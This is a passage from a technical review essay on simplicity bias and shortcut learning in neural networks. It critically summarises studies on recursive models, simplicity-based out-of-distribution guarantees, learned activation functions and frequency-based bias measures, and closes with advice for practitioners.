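If the data cannot rule out a shortcut, another option is to remove the shortcut from the network's input. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* tests this with six-layer transformers that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with single-digit answers. One model reads the whole record of the calculation so far. The recursive model reads only the current subproblem and passes the answer back. Both train on the same calculations, with records of up to 595 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

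| Length of record, relative to the training limit | Reads whole record | Reads current subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2 | 99.6 |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1 | 92.4 |
| over 5 times | 9.7 | 76.4 |

The paper proves that a transformer reading the whole record can imitate the recursive model with only a constant-factor increase in size, so the failure isn't due to limited capacity. It also considers the case where a rule that uses the whole record fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem. It proves that this shorter rule must get some familiar subproblem wrong when that subproblem appears alone.

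The table alone doesn't show that the first model learned a shortcut. Longer records put tokens in positions that didn't occur in training, while the recursive model's inputs mostly stay at familiar lengths. In the paper's other example, which is closer to a shortcut, a value from an inner step happens to equal the final answer throughout training, and the model that reads the whole record can learn to copy it. The recursive model has no access to that value once the value is outside the current subproblem, so its preference for short rules does less harm because fewer wrong rules are available.

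### When the true rule is the simplest

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, study a case where simplicity seems to help. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on small pictures of circles that varied in background (light or dark), color (blue or red) and size (large or small). They coded each attribute as 0 or 1 and trained the model on 50,000 images of each of the combinations 000, 001, 010 and 100. The model then generated accurate images of the other four combinations, none of which were in the training set.

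They reduced this to a simpler task, training a two-layer network to output its own three-number input. After training on 400 points clustered around the same four combinations, the network also gave the right output near the other four.

These four combinations are enough to determine any function that is linear apart from a constant. Such a function of three inputs has four unknowns for each output, and the four training points fix them all, so the identity is the only one that fits. A function that fits the training points but gives wrong outputs near 110 can't have this form, so it is more complex by most measures.

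In Ge and colleagues' training data, each attribute varies by itself, which never happens in a dataset with a perfect shortcut. Suppose only 00 and 11 occur in training, the label equals both attributes, and the first attribute is the core feature. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data. The weights with the smallest norm are one half each, and they give 0.5 for the input 10, halfway between the two labels. The core rule, with weights 1 and 0, has twice the squared norm.

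To compare the simplicity of good and bad solutions, they also trained networks to generalize badly. They used the same kind of training points plus 400 points near the other four combinations, with altered outputs. Some outputs were shifted randomly, some belonged to a different combination, and some were moved part or all of the way towards the opposite one. These networks had larger weights than the one that generalized.

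But the failing networks trained on twice as many points over a larger region, which may have raised their norms even without the altered outputs. One network in the last group got 400 extra points with correct outputs, so comparing it with the others in that group is fairer and isolates the effect of learning a wrong function. Even then, the experiment covers only wrong functions that the researchers chose, most of them irregular. It doesn't include a wrong function simpler than the right one, which is the case that matters for shortcuts.

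### Guarantees with a simplicity gap

Ge and colleagues then prove guarantees for a learner that minimizes the training loss plus a penalty $\lambda R(\beta)$, where $\beta$ are the model's parameters and $R$ measures complexity, for example by the squared norm. Many parameter settings may fit the training distribution equally well, and the theorems assume that the true setting $\beta^*$ has the smallest $R$ among them.

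In the constant-gap case, every other setting that fits has a complexity at least $\Delta$ higher. With $n$ examples and a suitable $\lambda$, the excess loss on the new distribution is at most

$$\frac{A\log n}{n}+\frac{B\log n}{\Delta^2 n},$$

for constants $A$ and $B$ that depend on the problem. $A$ is large when the new distribution depends on parameters that the training data measure poorly. Halving the gap quadruples the second term, so the learner needs much more data when a wrong solution is almost as simple as the true one.

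The vanishing-gap theorem is meant for cases where other solutions come arbitrarily close to the simplest one in complexity. It assumes that any solution whose complexity exceeds the minimum by a small amount $\Delta$ lies within a distance $\Delta^\tau$ of $\beta^*$, with $\tau\ge9$. The bound then shrinks at the slightly slower rate $n^{-(1-2/(3\tau))}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is about $n^{-0.93}$ for $\tau=9$.

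This condition appears to rule out the cases it was meant to cover. If the solutions form a straight line and $R$ is the squared norm, a solution at distance $d$ from the simplest one has a gap of $\Delta = d^2$. Then $d = \Delta^{1/2}$, so $\tau$ is only one half. The theorems also require $R$ to be smooth, so over small distances its value changes at most in proportion to the distance. This means $\tau$ cannot exceed 1 if solutions come arbitrarily close to $\beta^*$. That leaves the constant-gap theorem as the useful result.

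The constant-gap theorem doesn't formally cover ordinary neural networks. Swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the function or the norm, so there is no gap. Ge and colleagues discuss a similar example and propose treating such settings as equivalent, but leave the proof for later work. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the best solution directly, which gradient descent may not do.

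The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the true rule is the simplest. If a shortcut fit the training distribution perfectly and had the smallest $R$, then by the same reasoning the learner would converge on the shortcut just as quickly. Gradient starvation can likewise be a useful regularizer when the features it suppresses are unreliable.

### Learning a different bias

If a preference for simplicity suits only some tasks, adjusting it should help on the others. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues test this by changing the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its input. They represent the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a new network with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusts the function to reduce the loss on held-out data. They then use the learned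 function in ordinary training.

For image classification, the learned functions did little better than ReLU. Starting from ReLU, the search found a slightly smoother version resembling the widely used GeLU. Starting from zero, it found wave-like functions that performed about as well. ReLU therefore seems close to a good solution for these datasets, but not the only one.

The result was different when the network had to perform regression on the same images, outputting the class number as a single value. The table gives accuracy after rounding each output to the nearest class number.

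| Dataset | ReLU | Function learned for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% |

More complex functions, measured by total variation, were more accurate on the regression tasks but not on the classification tasks. This makes sense because the regression tasks predict the class number. In CIFAR-10, automobiles are class 1 and trucks are class 9, so the output has to jump across most of its range between two similar-looking vehicles. This requires a more complex function even though the images are the same. Whether a simplicity bias suits a dataset therefore depends on the targets as well as the inputs.

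On 16 tabular datasets, such as electricity prices and demand, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied by dataset, and simple functions worked best on some.

The largest gains were on algorithmic tasks such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27. ReLU networks often fit the training examples long before they do well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. Networks with a learned activation function reached high test accuracy about ten times faster on this addition task. A single function trained on 22 such tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

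These tasks are complex only by some measures. The function learned for modular addition looks like a sine wave, which repeats at regular intervals, as remainders do. A rule with many oscillations has high total variation but a short description in terms of sines. The result is therefore better evidence that ReLU favors the wrong kind of simplicity for the task than that the task needs a complex rule.

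Teney and colleagues also trained networks on a ten-class version of the MNIST-CIFAR task. Networks with ReLU activations scored at chance when only the photograph indicated the class. An activation function learned for the photographs made the networks use them more, even though the digit and the photograph still indicated the same class in the training data. Testing the causal claim requires weakening the preference for the simple feature while holding the data fixed, and this experiment comes close to doing that.

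The search rewarded accuracy on photographs with uninformative digits, so the activation functions it found could have favoured photographs through a property unrelated to simplicity. Accuracy on photographs also stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone, and with enough training the networks returned to relying mainly on the digits. Finally, the search needed validation images that showed which feature to use, and anyone with such images could instead use them to retrain the last layer or to choose between diverse models.

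### Measuring the bias by frequency

These networks were all small, but Chang and colleagues examine larger CLIP models on several kinds of image task. They argue that total variation can't distinguish a simple function with large outputs from a complex one, so they separately measure the network's response to coarse and fine detail.

They measure simplicity bias as the ratio of a network's sensitivity to low-frequency image content to its sensitivity to high-frequency content. To measure low-frequency sensitivity, they take two images from different classes, gradually replace only the low-frequency part of one with that of the other, and record how much the network's output varies along the way. They then repeat the procedure with the high-frequency part.

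When Chang and colleagues made the activation function of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 smoother by lowering $\beta$ from 1.0 to 0.7, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.39, while the measure based on total variation barely changed, staying between 0.31 and 0.32. The table shows how these networks performed on shifted versions of CIFAR-10, including CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which are newly collected test sets for the same classes. The last column shows scores for other ResNet-50s, which the researchers fine-tuned on iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras.

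| $\beta$ | Ratio (CIFAR-10 networks) | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | iWildCam networks, shifted data (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.2% | 86.0% | 79.7% | 27.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 90.9% | 86.0% | 79.5% | 27.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.4% | 87.7% | 81.3% | 28.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.3% | 87.2% | 78.6% | not reported |

A stronger simplicity bias helped on the new CIFAR test sets and, up to a point, on corrupted images. But it made the CIFAR-10 networks less robust to gradient-based attacks, so the best setting depends on the type of failure. It also depends on the type of corruption: at $\beta=0.7$, accuracy fell from 38.6% to 26.2% on images with shot noise (random grain) but rose from 92.3% to 93.9% on blurred images. The vision transformer did best on corrupted images with no adjustment.

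Some of these differences are small. The accuracies on the new CIFAR test sets are consistent with each set having 2,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so neighbouring rows are hard to rank. Chang and colleagues report that a stronger bias improved iWildCam performance, but they average the results on familiar and shifted data. ResNet-50's score on familiar data rose from 42.5 to 46.2 at $\beta=0.9$, while its score on shifted data hardly changed. ResNet-101's score on shifted data rose from 27.5 to 30.9 at $\beta=0.9$, then fell back to 27.8 at $\beta=0.8$.

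The tests with the clearest gains also don't pit a simple shortcut against a complex core feature. The new CIFAR images show the same kinds of object under similar conditions, and a network that relies less on fine detail may be less sensitive to small differences in how the images were collected. Running the same comparison on Waterbirds or CelebA and reporting worst-group accuracy would show whether a stronger simplicity bias also increases reliance on shortcuts.

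### What one would need to know in advance

To predict whether the bias will help, a practitioner has to know which rules could fit the training data and which of them will still hold in use. The training data can't show which rules will hold, so for the bird photographs, someone has to know that the network will be used with new cameras or in new habitats.

The practitioner also needs to know how easily the particular network learns each rule. Training it on one feature at a time gives an estimate, as in Marty and colleagues' experiments, but this requires shuffling or removing the other features, which is easy with coloured digits but hard with X-rays. For a pretrained network, this training has to start from the pretrained weights, since pretraining can change which rules are easiest to learn. Teney and colleagues list as an open problem how to predict, before training, whether an architecture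 suits a dataset.

How well a shortcut predicts the label matters as much as how simple it is. Practitioners should check how often the shortcut is wrong in the training data and whether it still adds information once the network uses the core feature. In the chest X-ray study, the hospital would have remained informative even to a network that recognized pneumonia fairly well, so adding more images with the same imbalance would probably not have made a network ignore the hospital.

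A small labelled sample from the new conditions can replace much of this analysis. A practitioner can train the network on increasing fractions of the training data and measure accuracy on that sample each time. If accuracy is still rising when all the data is used, more data should help. If it rises and then falls, the network is probably adopting a complex cue specific to the training conditions, and a stronger preference for simplicity or a smaller training set may work better. If it stays near chance while ordinary test accuracy is high, the shortcut probably predicts the training labels almost perfectly, and the practitioner needs counterexamples or a way to hide the shortcut. Each run should be trained to completion, because effects such as shortcut saturation can change which feature a network uses late in training.
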